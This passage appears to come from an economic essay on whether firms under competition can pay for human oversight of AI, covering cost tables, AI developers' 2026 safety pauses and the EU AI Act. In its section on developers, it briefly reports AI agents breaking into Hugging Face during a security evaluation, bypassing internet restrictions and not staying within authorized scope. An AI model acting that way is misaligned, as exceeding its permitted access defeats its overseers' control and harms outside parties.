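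Customers can interrupt this process if they value review and can tell which firms do it. A hospital buying diagnostic software may demand evidence of human checks, and a new supplier without a track record may have to provide more than an established one. A shopper comparing two prices online has no practical way to demand such evidence.

### How long the money would last

Even if a firm can pay for reviewers today, its other costs may fall while the cost of reviewers doesn't. The table starts with other costs of 95 per unit and shows how many years pass before oversight makes up 15% of total cost, which is the top of the plausible range for a typical manufacturer's excess cost.

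| Oversight cost per unit | Other costs fall 5% a year | Other costs fall 20% a year | Other costs fall 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (every decision) | 24 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 55 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| 0.1 (2% of decisions) | 100 years | 23 years | 10 years |

Costs could fall by 20% or 40% a year only where AI does almost all the work. A steelmaker still has to buy ore and energy, so its total costs would fall much more slowly. The calculation also assumes that review costs the same each year and saves the firm nothing. If reviewers prevent expensive errors, the firm can afford review for longer, but these savings shrink as the AI improves.

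The results in the table depend on prices falling along with costs. A company that controls its market and keeps charging 100 while its other costs fall to 9.5 can easily afford to spend 5 on oversight. Cheaper AI therefore makes oversight harder to afford in a competitive market but easier in a protected one, although the protected firm's owner may still prefer to keep the money.

Lower prices might also leave customers more willing to pay for human checks. Someone who used to pay 100 for tax advice and now pays 15 could decide that an accountant's review is worth another 5. That fee would cover the review, so the firm wouldn't need slack to fund it. But a customer who has never had a problem with the cheaper service may see no reason to spend the extra 5.

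### What AI developers did in 2026

AI developers provide an early test, because several compete hard while saying they value safety. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

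A lead is slack measured in time. A developer that is 12 weeks ahead can pause for two weeks and still be 10 weeks ahead, while one that is a week ahead would fall behind. Anthropic's policy explicitly links pausing to having a lead, which fits Kokotajlo's idea that developers compete over dates. A promise to pause that depends on a lead is therefore weakest when competitors are close.

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused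 its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, saying it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools (Press Trust of India, September 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). According to Reuters, it also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests (September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

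These pauses weigh against the strongest version of the claim that competition leaves no room for safety. OpenAI gave up a planned release while its competitors were still launching models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later.

But the pauses are weaker evidence that slack can pay for oversight that earns nothing. They followed serious incidents, and another incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, so pausing may have been in the companies' commercial interest. The pauses were also temporary. A two-week pause has a limited cost, while paying someone to review every decision adds to the cost of each sale for as long as the review continues. And the August pauses covered only part of the companies' work. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted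 its largest training run.

Few ordinary firms have OpenAI's resources. In the same week that the shelved release became public, Reuters reported on the company's plan to raise at least $30 billion (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, September 2026). A company with such investors can survive a delay that would ruin a regional insurer. Its leaders can also order a pause, whereas reviewers in an ordinary firm depend on a departmental budget.

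We can therefore learn more about ordinary firms when the developers give up a safety practice than when they keep one. If a rich company with a stated commitment to safety won't promise to pause unless it is well ahead, a firm with a profit of 5 per unit and no such commitment is unlikely to accept a lasting disadvantage. If the rich company does pause, the poorer firm may still be unable to.

AI developers have looked for ways to make their rivals share the cost. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) that OpenAI had called for binding regulation. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to MercoPress in *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (September 2026), so a company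 could save money by violating it without breaking the law.

### A legal duty to keep people involved

A binding law reduces the profit a firm loses by keeping human oversight, because its competitors have to pay for oversight too. In the earlier example with four similar firms, a practice costing 3 per unit cut a firm's profit from 5 to 2.6 if it adopted the practice alone, but only to 4.4 if all four did. When a law requires oversight at every firm, customers likewise pay most of the cost, and no firm loses business to a competitor without reviewers.

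The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires organizations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. The first were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a European lender that pays for oversight beyond what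 other laws require may still be paying for something its rivals don't.

The Act will protect only some kinds of oversight. It doesn't require anyone to approve each decision, so firms can comply with a small team that monitors the system and can stop it. Code review at most software companies falls outside the high-risk list. Where the duty applies, it supports several of the six premises. Managers can't legally drop the required oversight to save money, and new entrants in the same market have to pay for it too. The firm also has to find the money in a bad year, even if that means cutting another payment.

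How well a duty of oversight works depends on enforcement. Suppose a firm saves 5 per unit by ignoring the duty and has a one in ten chance each year of being caught. To deter this, the fine must be at least 50 for every unit the firm makes in a year, which is half of its revenue at a price of 100. If the required oversight costs only 0.1 per unit, a fine of 1 per unit is enough. A narrow duty to check the most dangerous decisions is therefore easier to enforce than a duty to check everything, and it gives honest firms less reason to fear competitors who cheat.

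Inspectors can easily confirm that a firm employs reviewers, but they will find it harder to tell whether those reviewers pay attention. A firm could comply on paper by employing reviewers who approve everything. Regulators could test for this by planting known errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Some researchers suggest that firms run this test themselves.

Laws can also weaken as AI spreads. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend money influencing governments and public opinion. The saving from abolishing a duty grows as other costs fall, so firms would have more reason to lobby against it. Firms bound by a duty also remain at a disadvantage against competitors it doesn't cover. European firms that sell abroad may face rivals without reviewers, much as railroads that employed firemen under an agreement faced truckers who had never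 signed it.
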